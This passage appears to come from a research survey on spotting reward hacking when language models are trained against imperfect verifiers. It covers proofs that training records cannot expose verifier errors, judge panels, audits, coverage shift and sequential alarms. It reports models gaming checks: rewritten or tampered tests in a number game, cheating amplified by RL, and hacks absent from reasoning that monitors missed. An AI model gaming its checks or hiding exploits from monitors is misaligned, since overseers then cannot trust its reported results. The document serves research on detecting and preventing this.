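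A repaired verifier can also reject honest solutions. Zarov and colleagues had to correct 23 environments in which graders blocked honest builds or hid results. This error is hard to notice after a re-score, because an honest solution that loses its score looks like an exploit. The error may also become more common as policies improve. Huang and colleagues found that strict rule-based checkers of mathematics were right about more than 99% of the answers they accepted, but rejected an average of 14% of correct answers, usually because the answers were in an unexpected form. They rejected more of the correct answers from stronger models, which could solve problems with more complicated answers. An evaluator who made a verifier this strict and then re-scored a much-improved policy could mistake some of its real progress for exploitation.

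Some researchers examine the verifier's decisions instead of its code. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained models to find counterexamples to false mathematical claims, using thousands of small checking programs written by another AI. Many of these programs use shortcuts that are wrong in theory but work on the cases that arise, so reviewing their code would have produced a long list of flaws that made no difference. Instead, the researchers had an expert judge 177 of the trained models' answers. The programs were right about 173 of them, and none of the four errors came from a faulty program or suggested exploitation. Two of the 101 accepted answers were wrong, although with a sample of that size the true rate could be as high as 7%. This check required trusted labels on new outputs, which a search for flaws is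 partly meant to make unnecessary.

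## Can anything short of new correctness labels separate the two cases?

Trusted labels on the policy's current outputs are expensive, so other approaches try to use fewer or none. Researchers disagree about how far that can work. Moya and colleagues proved in September 2026 that even a complete record of training is not enough to separate the two cases if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) says that a verifier cannot distinguish an honest answer from a stolen one, but that learned reward models and monitors should catch such cases "to some extent". These claims can both be true, because the proof covers only methods that use no information about the task beyond the verifier's verdicts.

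### Two worlds with the same training record

The proof uses *correctness assignments*, complete lists of which outputs are right and which wrong. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct output, so an assignment is compatible with the verifier if it marks every rejected output as wrong. It can mark accepted outputs either way. The 400 unaudited programs in the running example therefore allow 2⁴⁰⁰ compatible assignments.

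Suppose a developer trains the same policy in two worlds, with the same verifier, problems, starting weights and random numbers. All 400 programs are right in World A, but 120 of them are wrong in World B.

1. Before the first step, the two training records are identical.
2. If the records are identical up to some step, so are the policies. Both therefore get the same problem and write the same output.
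3. The verdict depends only on the problem and the output, so the verifier returns the same verdict in both worlds.
4. The training algorithm receives the same output and verdict, so it makes the same update, and the records are still identical after the step.

Steps 2 to 4 apply to every training step, so the records stay identical in both worlds. A monitor that uses only the record must raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither, so it is wrong in one of them. Randomizing the monitor does not help. If it detects the errors in World B 90% of the time, it also raises a false alarm in World A 90% of the time.

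The record can't separate the two cases, even if it includes every output, probability and gradient, as well as the results of extra queries to the same verifier. Longer training doesn't help either. If the verifier also rejects some correct outputs, even more assignments of correctness labels fit the record, so the two cases still can't be separated.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses the same device for an agent whose observed reward may be corrupt. It pairs each environment with a mirror image in which good and bad states are swapped, but a different corruption produces the same observed rewards. In one example, a household robot gets the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. From its rewards alone, the robot cannot tell whether the corrupt reward is the one for showering or the one for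 some other activity, such as baking cakes.

### Finding the errors or training them away

A monitor can know that some outputs are incorrect without knowing which ones. Let World C be World B with the labels of the 400 programs swapped, so that the 120 incorrect programs become correct and the 280 correct ones become incorrect. The training record is again the same. Any guess about whether a particular program is correct is wrong in exactly one of these two worlds, so the monitor's chance of error is at least 50% in one of them.

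A developer may not need to find each error if training can make errors rarer without making correct outputs rarer. Moya and colleagues call this *selective control* and show that a developer cannot guarantee it from the training record. Suppose an update makes the 120 programs less probable and the other 280 no less probable. In World B the 120 programs are errors, so the update does what the developer wants. In World C they are correct, so the same update makes correct programs less probable and does not reduce the errors.

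A penalty for drifting from a reference policy has the same limitation. If the average KL divergence from the reference is *K*, the probability of an accepted error can differ from the reference policy's by at most √(*K*/2). With *K* = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points, so if 5% of the reference policy's outputs are accepted errors, at most 15% of the trained policy's are. The penalty limits accepted errors, but it also pulls the policy back toward the reference when training has made it more accurate.

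### When the score rises and correctness falls

With an acceptance rate *p* and a hacked share *q*, the share of outputs that are both accepted and correct, *p*(1 − *q*), changes during training at the rate

(1 − *q*) × (rate of change of *p*) − *p* × (rate of change of *q*)

Correctness falls while the score rises if the second term is larger than the first. Suppose *p* is 70% and *q* is 30%. If one training step raises *p* by 1 percentage point and *q* by 2, the policy gains about 0.7 points of correct outputs from higher acceptance and loses about 1.4 because more of the accepted outputs are wrong.

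This condition builds on a definition from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which calls a proxy *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. If a robot should clean three equally important rooms but earns reward only for the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. When policies can choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. Almost every imperfect verifier is therefore hackable. But Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked, and the condition above describes when training moves from the better policy to the worse one.

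Moya and colleagues also identify two drivers of a growing hacked share. For each group of outputs (correct, accepted but wrong, and rejected), there is a direction in which the policy's weights can move to make that group more probable. Call these directions *G*, *H* and *N*. Then

rate of change of log[*q*/(1 − *q*)] = *p*(1 − *p*) × [(*H* − *G*)·(*G* − *N*) + *q* × |*H* − *G*|²]

The last term is the *hack bias*, which is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted outputs, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common.

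The other term is the *leakage* from correctness to hacking. It is positive when a change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones favours accepted errors even more. Suppose rejected programs are usually badly formatted, correct ones are tidier and accepted errors are the tidiest. A policy that learns to write tidily will then produce more correct programs, but accepted errors will increase faster. Leakage can also be negative, and then it opposes the hack bias.

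A simulation with an artificial policy shows how much leakage matters. The policy started with two-thirds of its outputs accepted and a hacked share of 30%, which gave a hack bias of 1.2. The researchers ran the simulation three times, varying only the features of the rejected outputs. With a leakage of +1, correctness soon began to fall. With −1, it rose for a while before falling, and with −3 it rose throughout. The accepted outputs were the same at the start of all three runs, so auditing them then would have found a 30% hacked share each time.

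The formula assumes exact gradients and infinitely small updates. It also describes only the current policy, because the three directions change as training proceeds.

### Correcting training with audits

The digit-string experiment, in which copying a hint was enough to satisfy the verifier, tests these ideas on a real language model. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier rejects. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, which used 320 answers in total, and repeated this with five random seeds.

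Ordinary GRPO raised the score but made correct answers much rarer. To reverse this, the researchers audited some of the accepted answers and estimated which direction of weight change makes the model give more wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The raw correction subtracts that direction from each update. But it can make correct answers rarer too, because correct and incorrect answers depend on the same weights.

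*Projected audit correction* first removes the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so with that rate fixed, any drop in accepted errors means an equal rise in accepted correct answers.

| Training | Accepted answers audited | Acceptance rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
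| Ordinary GRPO | None | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Raw correction | All | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Projected correction | All | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Raw correction | Half | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | Half | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| Raw correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |

With a quarter of accepted answers audited, the projected correction used an average of 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for a full audit. The raw correction did at least as well by the end, so the benefit came from the labels, and the projection mainly sped up learning. With full auditing, 85.0% of answers to a separate set of prompts were correct after five rounds under the projected correction, compared with 65.6% under the raw correction.

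The theorem behind projected audit correction assumes that the audited set contains every accepted error the policy could produce at any point in training. If the policy finds an error outside that set, the correction does not target it directly, and the verifier continues to reward it. Partial coverage can still work if the unaudited errors are similar enough to the audited ones that suppressing the audited errors also suppresses the rest.

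The digit experiment is an easy case because every prompt offered the same shortcut, copying the hint. The researchers also drew new audits each round, so the sample could have included any new kind of error. In simulations with a fixed audit set, accepted errors remained common when the set covered only a small fraction of them. The result for a quarter of the answers therefore shows that a few labels can suppress a common, uniform exploit, but it doesn't show that they would suppress one the policy discovers later.

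### Knowledge that the proof excludes

The digit task also shows how little the theorem assumes a monitor knows. Each prompt states the replacement rules, so the training record contains them, and a short program could apply them to grade every answer correctly. The theorem doesn't cover such a program, because whoever writes it knows that the correct answers are the ones that follow the rules, and that knowledge rules out World A.

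Moya and colleagues say that their results do not mean every monitor fails on every task. Knowing what a task requires can rule out the assignments that the proof depends on. A method that uses no new labels must therefore make an assumption that rules out the wrong assignments, and it is only as reliable as that assumption.

Isomorphic perturbation testing rests on an unusually clear assumption, which *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* states as genuine rule induction being invariant under renaming. Without that assumption, checking an answer against renamed trains cannot distinguish the two worlds, because the theorem still applies when the verifier is queried more times. The assumption makes the result informative by excluding every world in which a list of named trains is a correct answer.

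In the train puzzles, the assumption follows from logic. In other tasks, an evaluator may change a detail that matters, or fail to change the one the exploit depends on.

### Three judges and one missing fact

A panel of judges can sometimes reveal the share of correct outputs without any labels. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows that three judges are enough if each accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones, and if their errors are independent among correct outputs and among wrong ones.

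Let *θ* be the share of outputs that are correct, and let *J*₁, *J*₂ and *J*₃ be the differences between the rates at which each judge accepts correct and wrong outputs. For outputs of one kind, the covariance between the verdicts of judges *j* and *k*, which measures how far they vary together, is

*θ*(1 − *θ*) × *Jⱼ* × *Jₖ*

and the corresponding measure for all three judges is

*θ*(1 − *θ*)(1 − 2*θ*) × *J*₁ × *J*₂ × *J*₃

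The three pairs and the one triple give four equations for four unknowns. Two judges are not enough because they would give only one equation for three unknowns.

Suppose 70% of the 400 programs are correct, and each judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Each judge then accepts 66% of the programs. The verdicts would look identical if only 30% of the programs were correct and each judge accepted 10% of the correct ones and 90% of the wrong ones. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proves that the equations for three independent classifiers have exactly two solutions, the truth and its mirror image, just as World C mirrors World B.

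Assuming that judges are better than chance selects the first solution. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses a weaker assumption: if three independent annotators are all informative, knowing whether one of them is better or worse than chance is enough. An evaluator might therefore need only one fact from outside the panel.

But that fact has to hold for the policy's new outputs, and training can make it false. If the policy learns to write wrong programs that look better than correct ones, judges that rely on appearance may accept the wrong ones more often. The calculation would then give 70% as the share of correct programs when the true share is 30%.

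Of the two assumptions, independence of the judges' errors is less likely to hold in practice. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, making the errors more dependent raised the average error of the label-free estimate from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. An estimate that used human labels on a random 10% of outputs stayed within 1 point on average. An evaluator who knows a limit on the dependence can report a range instead of a single figure, but that limit has to come from evidence other than the same three judges, such as human labels.

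Judges on a real panel can make strongly correlated errors. If Kohli's nine judges had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 72% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such question. Established methods of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

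Similarly, Everitt and colleagues say that an agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each state either from a place known to be safe or from more than twice as many places as can be corrupt. A trusted label corresponds to an observation from a safe place. By the same reasoning, a majority vote of nine judges is reliable only if at most four are wrong about any given output.

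### Traces that exploitation may not leave

Monitoring works only if exploiting the verifier leaves a trace that honest work does not, and the monitor can recognise that trace. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports cases in which the policy's written reasoning contained no such trace. In one task, models wrote answers up to three times longer than the stated word limit, while their reasoning was mostly about staying within it. The monitors scored at most 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, mainly because they missed hacks.

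Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna raised the monitor's two main scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. The stronger monitor helped when the reasoning included a draft solution it could check, where it was acting more like a second verifier than a detector of bad intentions.

If a monitor influences training, its errors must also be ones that the policy cannot learn to exploit. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested how much this matters by taking true labels of hacking and randomly flipping some of them to create artificial monitors. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these monitors suppressed hacking at least as well as real probes and model judges that were equally or more accurate before training. With the 90% monitor, honest attempts earned an average reward of about 1.25, more than hacking did.

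This result supports the case for labels. The artificial monitors worked because their mistakes were random, and the researchers could make them random only because they had the true labels. A developer with a real monitor has to find out whether its mistakes are concentrated on the outputs that training favours.

### What each approach assumes

| Approach | What it assumes | How the assumption can be false |
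|---|---|---|
| Distance from the audited region | The score tracks the goal on familiar outputs, and errors lie elsewhere | A familiar error becomes more common, or a real solution is unfamiliar |
| Other verifiers | They beat chance on the new outputs, and their errors are independent | Models share blind spots, or the policy learns to write convincing errors |
| Changed tasks | Correct solutions survive the change and exploits do not | The changed detail matters, or the exploit does not depend on it |
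| Monitors | Exploitation leaves a trace that the monitor recognises | The reasoning omits the exploit, or the error is an ordinary oversight |
| Repaired verifier | The repair removes the flaws that matter and rejects no correct outputs | Other flaws remain, or a new test is faulty |
| Trusted labels | Reviewers are right, and each output has a known chance of selection | Reviewers overlook the same defect as the verifier |

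The assumptions differ in how an evaluator could check them. An evaluator can check some with old labels alone. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, rely on the correlation between the score and the true reward under the reference policy, which a developer can estimate from that policy's outputs. Others follow from the definition of the task, as in the train puzzles or a formal proof, so an evaluator needs no new labels. But without new labels, an evaluator can only assume that judges still beat chance or that a monitor still recognises exploits, because both depend on what the policy produces now.

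Ameur and colleagues therefore recommend random human audits as the default when there is a budget for them, with the judge panel as a secondary check. The two can also be combined. Suppose a judge approves 340 of the 400 programs, and an evaluator labels a random 40 of the 400. The labels show that the judge wrongly approved seven programs and wrongly rejected one. Each labelled program stands for ten, so the estimated number of correct programs is

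340 − 7 × 10 + 1 × 10 = 280

This estimate is right on average if the labels are right, however bad the judge is. A good judge makes the estimate more precise, so the evaluator needs fewer labels.

How much this reduces the number of labels needed depends on the judge's ability. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, corrections of this kind can at most halve that number. This limit will often apply when a policy appears to have solved problems that no other model can solve.

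## Does an audit stay valid as the policy improves?

As training changes the policy, the policy may start to fail in ways that a fixed verifier is worse at catching. One response is to audit the policy's latest outputs and, if the verifier does badly on them, to *refresh* it by training it further on those outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński object that the audit score can fall sharply because the policy has improved, and that a refresh can then ruin a sound verifier.

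### Fewer failures, but harder to detect

Old audits go out of date. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 language models solve problems from 12 benchmarks and judge the solutions without an answer key. The judges were much worse at detecting stronger models' errors, and only slightly better at recognising their correct solutions. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier's chance of rejecting a wrong answer fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger. These comparisons are between different models, and Gupta and Joshi caution that nobody had measured the effect directly during reinforcement learning.

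*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed a single policy as it learned to make a simulated robot arm put a small cube in a tray. The policy was a scripted controller with a few adjustable settings, such as the height at which the arm releases the cube. In each round the arm made 100 attempts, the simulator identified the true successes, and the researchers refitted the settings to those. A vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, also judged a picture of each result from a low camera in front of the tray. Its verdicts were not used in training, so the policy could not have learned to exploit it.

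The failure of interest was a hover, in which the arm is still holding the cube above the tray floor.

| | Untrained | Refitted to all attempts | Trained on true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that ended in a hover | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Share of hovers below the tray's rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |
| Share of hovers the judge accepted | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
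| Accepted hovers among all attempts | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

(Each figure is an average over 20 runs of 500 attempts.)

The trained policy made far fewer undetected errors, but the share of hovers that the judge missed rose by 18.9 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 28.1). Guan and colleagues call this *coverage shift*. It probably happened because the tray's rim hides the gap under a cube held low. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

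An evaluator who relied on the judge's old miss rate of 31% would undercount the failures. Over all the runs, the trained policy hovered 175 times and the judge rejected 89 of these. From those 89 rejections, the evaluator would estimate only about 129 hovers.

Part of the shift may be specific to this controller. Refitting to all attempts, good and bad, already produced more than half of the increase. The controller also kept at least a 2% chance of not letting go, and it used the same height setting whether or not it let go, so learning to place cubes lower could also lower the hovers. A neural network might not link the two heights.

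### Why a perfect verifier can appear to fail

Trusted labels on fresh outputs would have revealed the robot judge's new miss rate. Cieślak and Łubiński object more specifically to testing a verifier for one requirement against success on the whole task. Many tasks have several requirements with a separate verifier for each, as when a rubric lists criteria.

Suppose a mathematics answer must be correct and appear in a box, but one verifier checks only for the box. The auditor scores that verifier by its AUC (short for AUROC, the measure used for anomaly detectors), which here is the chance that the verifier ranks a random success above a random failure, counting ties as half.

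Some failures have no box, while others have a box around a wrong answer. Let *q* be the share of failures that already meet the verifier's requirement, here the boxed but wrong answers. (This *q* is not the hacked share.) A random failure lacks a box with probability 1 − *q*, and then the chance that a success outranks it is *A*_own, which measures how well the verifier does its own job. With probability *q* the failure has a box, and the chance is *A*_cross. Therefore

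AUC = (1 − *q*) × *A*_own + *q* × *A*_cross

A perfect box verifier gives every boxed answer 1 and every other answer 0. It always ranks a success above an unboxed answer, so *A*_own = 1. It gives a success and a boxed wrong answer the same score, so every such comparison is a tie and *A*_cross = 1/2. Its audit score is

AUC = (1 − *q*) + *q*/2 = 1 − *q*/2

When Cieślak and Łubiński trained a model on grade-school math problems, the share of its answers that were in a box rose from 42% to 98%, and *q* rose from 0.16 to 0.96. The perfect verifier's score therefore fell from 0.92 to 0.52, barely better than guessing, although it was still right about every box. A learned verifier's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51, and it still ranked successes above unboxed answers 99.5% of the time.

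The low score doesn't show that the verifier is good, either. Before training, the score was 0.92 and *q* was 0.16, so *A*_own had to be at least 0.90. After training, the score was 0.52 and *q* was 0.96. Only 4% of the comparisons then involved an unboxed answer, so *A*_own could have been anything from 0 to 1.

The auditor can measure *A*_own directly by labelling which requirement each failure broke, but the number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *q*). Finding 40 unboxed failures would take about 48 labelled failures before training and 1,000 after it.

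A random sample with correctness labels can still be used to estimate the current share of accepted outputs that are wrong, whatever happens to *q*. But it contains little evidence of whether the verifier can still catch failures that the policy has stopped making. That matters if those failures might return, for example because developers use the verifier with another model or on new kinds of prompt.

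### When the worse verifier gets the higher score

An auditor may also use these scores to choose between verifiers. Suppose one verifier is better at its own job, with an *A*_own higher by *Δ*_own, while a rival has an *A*_cross higher by *Δ*_cross. The rival gets the higher audit score whenever

*q* > *Δ*_own / (*Δ*_own + *Δ*_cross)

Cieślak and Łubiński give an example from engine design, where a design has to be feasible and have the right mass. A learned feasibility verifier had an *A*_own of 0.966 and an *A*_cross of 0.519, compared with 1 and 0.5 for a perfect one. The learned verifier therefore outscores the perfect one when *q* is above 0.034/(0.034 + 0.019), or 0.64. After training, *q* was 0.97, and the learned verifier scored 0.532 while the perfect one scored 0.515. The learned verifier's scores happened to contain a little information about mass, which raised its audit score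 more than its mistakes about feasibility lowered it. The highest possible audit score goes to a predictor of success on the whole task, so a developer who keeps selecting verifiers this way will lose the specialised check.

It is unclear how often this happens. There was no reversal on the mathematics problems, because the learned verifier's *A*_cross was below one half. In a test on Reddit comments, the two requirements were that a comment show no annoyance and no gratitude. Mixing information about gratitude into the annoyance verifier lowered its AUC at detecting annoyance from 0.68 to 0.57 but raised its audit score from 0.44 to 0.68. However, Cieślak and Łubiński chose gratitude after an exploratory search, and with disapproval in its place, the two audit scores were too close to tell apart.

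### How a refresh can damage a sound verifier

Acting on a misleading score does more harm than just reading it. In Cieślak and Łubiński's main experiment, language models designed programs for processing heart recordings (ECGs). A design had to perform well and fit a device's limits on delay, computation and memory. The researchers trained verifiers to check the device limits, using designs from before the policies were trained, and these verifiers were essentially perfect. After the policies were trained, designs that broke the limits had become rare. In four runs with a Llama model, none appeared in any group of designs the researchers could evaluate.

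The researchers then updated the verifiers using the trained policies' designs and tested them on designs from before training. The table shows each verifier's AUC for separating designs that fit the limits from those that didn't.

| Data used for the refresh | Llama, neural network | Llama, decision trees | Phi, neural network | Phi, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refresh | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
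| New designs, labelled for the whole task | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| New designs, labelled for the device limits | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| The same, plus as many old designs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Training a verifier on labels for the whole task makes it reject designs that fit the device but perform badly. Training on labels for the device limits avoids that, but one verifier still fell to 0.765 because its new data contained too few designs that broke the limits. Adding old designs supplied more of them and prevented the damage in all four cases.

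When the verifiers refreshed with whole-task labels were used to pick the best of 16 designs, the damage led them to pick ones that broke the limits 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points more often. Yet the audit score rose in two of the four cases and fell in the other two, so a developer could not have relied on it to reveal the damage. Cieślak and Łubiński had predicted a clear rise for both Phi verifiers. This was the only one of their six registered predictions that failed.

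They also calculated that an automatic rule to refresh a verifier with whole-task labels whenever its audit score fell by at least 0.05 would have refreshed all four perfect verifiers and lowered their average AUC to 0.72. The same rule applied to a reference set of old designs with labels for the device limits would never have triggered a refresh.

The old data help because they contain failures. In the Reddit experiment, a verifier trained with only eight annoyed comments had an AUC of 0.545. Adding 80 randomly chosen comments raised the AUC to 0.550, while adding 80 annoyed ones instead raised it to 0.606.

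These verifiers were small, and device limits are an unusually clear requirement. Cieślak and Łubiński did not refresh a verifier the size of a language model. They cite existing systems for each part of the harmful loop, but none that runs the whole loop. Their results show that the loop can do damage, but not how often developers run it.

A refresh can also fail because the labels are not independent of the judge. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) studied image generators that also judge their own images. As the generator trained, the correlation between a frozen judge's scores and those of three outside models fell from 0.76 to 0.18. They then refreshed the judge five times on current images, using labels from the judge itself. Each refresh helped briefly, but the labels repeated the judge's mistakes, and the best correlation in each round fell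 from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds. Their remedy was to freeze the judge after a short warm-up and have the outside models score one image in 16.

### Changes where nobody collects outcomes

An audit that keeps collecting trusted labels can still miss a problem if it doesn't label the outputs where the problem occurs. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) analyses a company that uses an automatic evaluation to decide on changes to an AI product. The company releases changes with high scores, drops those with low scores and tests the rest in an experiment on real users. Once it adopts this rule, it learns the true effect only of changes with middling scores. The same gap arises when people review a policy's borderline outputs but don't check those the verifier passes with high confidence.

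Suppose developers begin to find changes that greatly raise the evaluation score without helping users. The company may not detect this by monitoring the scores, because their distribution may look the same as before. Checking whether user experiments still match the predictions may not reveal it either, because the experiments cover only changes with middling scores, where the old relationship may still hold. Schultzberg proves that, without outcome data from the released changes, any rate of harmful releases from 0% to 100% is consistent with everything the company observes.

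Schultzberg proposes running user experiments on a random fraction of the changes that would have been released anyway. In a simulation, the company had set its release rule so that at most 10% of releases would fail to help users. When large gains in the score stopped helping users, the share that failed to help rose to 31%, or about 6 of the 19 releases in each period. A monitor of the ordinary experiments detected the problem in 1.7% of runs. With random audits of 40% of releases, the same kind of monitor detected it in 96% of runs, typically after 3.5 periods.

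The simulated change also affected a few middling scores, so the ordinary experiments contained some evidence of it, but far too little. The audits don't have to delay a release, because the experiment can run alongside the release. The company can choose a rate below 40%, but it will take longer to notice a problem.

### An alarm that can run all the time

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if it is run once. Repeating the test after every new label during monitoring creates many more chances of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applied a common test of this kind to records in which nothing had changed, and the test raised a false alarm in 75% of them.

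Schultzberg and Li both use a *sequential* alarm, which stays valid however often one looks. It works like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose an audit found that 1% of accepted programs were wrong, and a reviewer now labels random accepted programs one at a time. The alarm starts with a stake of 1. Each correct program multiplies the stake by 0.95 and each wrong one by 5.95. If the error rate is still 1%, the stake stays the same on average:

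0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 5.95 = 1

If an alarm goes off when such a stake reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the audit runs. One wrong program among the first 20 leaves the stake at about 2.2, while three wrong programs raise it to about 88 and set off the alarm.

The guarantee depends on knowing the normal error rate. Schultzberg's simulation kept re-estimating the corresponding quantities, so its limit on the false-alarm rate was only a rule of thumb, although the actual false-alarm rate stayed below it.

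Sequential alarms can also be slow. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a test on a language model answering questions as the data gradually changed. The model's error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. An alarm using only scarce human labels went off at about step 530, and one that also used labels from another model went off at about step 500. A policy in training can change a great deal during such a delay.

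An alarm also doesn't show what has changed. Many verifiers are language models run by another company, which may update them without notice. Li therefore has the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set of human-labeled items, so any shift in those scores must come from the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. A stricter judge prompt was harder to identify because it also made the product appear to get worse. If the product's alarm goes off first, the method waits up to 300 more items for an alarm on the fixed set. It correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 such runs.

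### When to audit again, and on what

A change to the verifier, such as a new version, an edited prompt or a refresh, is a reason to run it on the fixed reference set before using its verdicts again. A change in the policy is a reason to label fresh outputs. One sign of such a change is unfamiliar outputs, which can be detected by a reader or by a fall in the effective sample size. Another is a large rise in the success rate, because the robot experiment suggests that the remaining failures may be of a harder kind. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at least at the start and end of training. Between these audits, regularly labeling a few randomly chosen outputs and applying a sequential alarm to the results can catch unexpected changes.

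If a component verifier's score against the whole task falls, the evaluator should find out which requirements the failures broke before refreshing anything.

The fresh part of the sample should be random and include outputs that the verifier accepts with confidence. The reference set should contain failures for each requirement, including those the current policy no longer produces, and cases that narrowly succeed or fail. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting missed failures both as a share of all attempts and as a share of failures, because in their experiment one rose while the other fell.

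Neither a fixed test set nor fresh samples can replace the other. The robot judge never changed, so its verdicts on a fixed set of pictures would have stayed the same while its miss rate rose. Guan and colleagues had such a set for this task and camera, and the judge accepted none of the failures in it. But all the hovers in the set were above the rim, and in later training runs, hovers made up 81% of the failures that the judge accepted. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues for this reason that evaluators must measure a verifier's blind spots on the errors of the model it checks, not on synthetic errors or those of other models. The ECG verifiers had the opposite problem. A refresh had damaged them, but fresh designs contained too few violations of the device limits to reveal the damage.

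The reference set should also include new kinds of failure found in fresh audits, but its core should stay unchanged so that results remain comparable over time. Failures used to update a verifier can't also be used to test it, so an evaluator has to save enough for both purposes while the policy still makes them.

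## Do policies discover verifier flaws or repeat errors they already made?

How long an audit stays useful depends partly on where the errors that the verifier accepts come from. A careful audit of the starting model covers most of what can go wrong if training mostly repeats errors that model already made, but it soon goes out of date if training makes rare errors common or produces exploits the starting model never used.

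The line between a rare exploit and a new one is not sharp. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy has written, so every exploit first appears by chance. Suppose the starting model uses an exploit in 1 of 10,000 outputs. An auditor who labels 300 outputs will probably miss it, but a training run with 256 outputs per step will produce it about once every 39 steps.

### Training on leaky tests

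The best evidence that policies repeat errors they already made comes from Zhang's Python exercises. Zhang trained two copies of each model on the same 250 exercises, with the same random seeds and computing budget. One copy was rewarded for passing the few original tests, and the other for passing the much larger set of extra tests. Each copy had five runs of 400 steps, and Zhang registered the main predictions before collecting the data.

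For the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests. On new problems, the copy trained with them did 0.20 points worse than the other copy, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. These weak tests inflated the training score but did little measurable harm to the model's ability.

Of this model's 2,821 programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, 47.57% were actually wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). Under an earlier version of the classification rules, the figure was 68.84%. It fell as Zhang found more cases where the extra tests were at fault.

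If the policy had been learning to exploit the tests, a growing share of the accepted programs should have failed the extra tests. That share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. If the acceptance rate rises while the share stays steady, accepted errors and accepted correct programs increase in the same proportion. Zhang also ran the other two models for 800 steps and again found no growth in the share. That result is convincing for one model, but for the other, the statistical test had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points.

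The untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang compared 11 recurring errors before and after training, among programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Nine of the errors were at least as common before training as after (seven with a different way of averaging). A small audit of 16 programs per exercise from the untrained models also predicted which exercises would have more errors. On exercises where the audit found a suspect program, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

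Auditing a stronger starting model may be harder. Zhang had two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, write programs for such exercises and then judge them without running them. They distinguished their own correct programs from their wrong programs that had been accepted with AUROCs of only 0.62 and 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.89 and 0.79 on the small models' programs. Each did about as badly on the other's programs as on its own, so it is more likely that stronger models' errors are harder to spot than that judges favour their own work, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out some favouritism.

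### How a trace of cheating grows

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that cheating grew much faster in the number game where a model can either solve the problem or tamper with it. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 example solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, passed by cheating, although nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat. The researchers fine-tuned several models on the examples and then trained them with GRPO.

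After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hardly ever cheated, but reinforcement learning then raised their cheating rates to between 80% and 90%. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its cheating rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the problems. This model did not find the exploit without the examples, so reinforcement learning must have amplified a habit it had learned from them.

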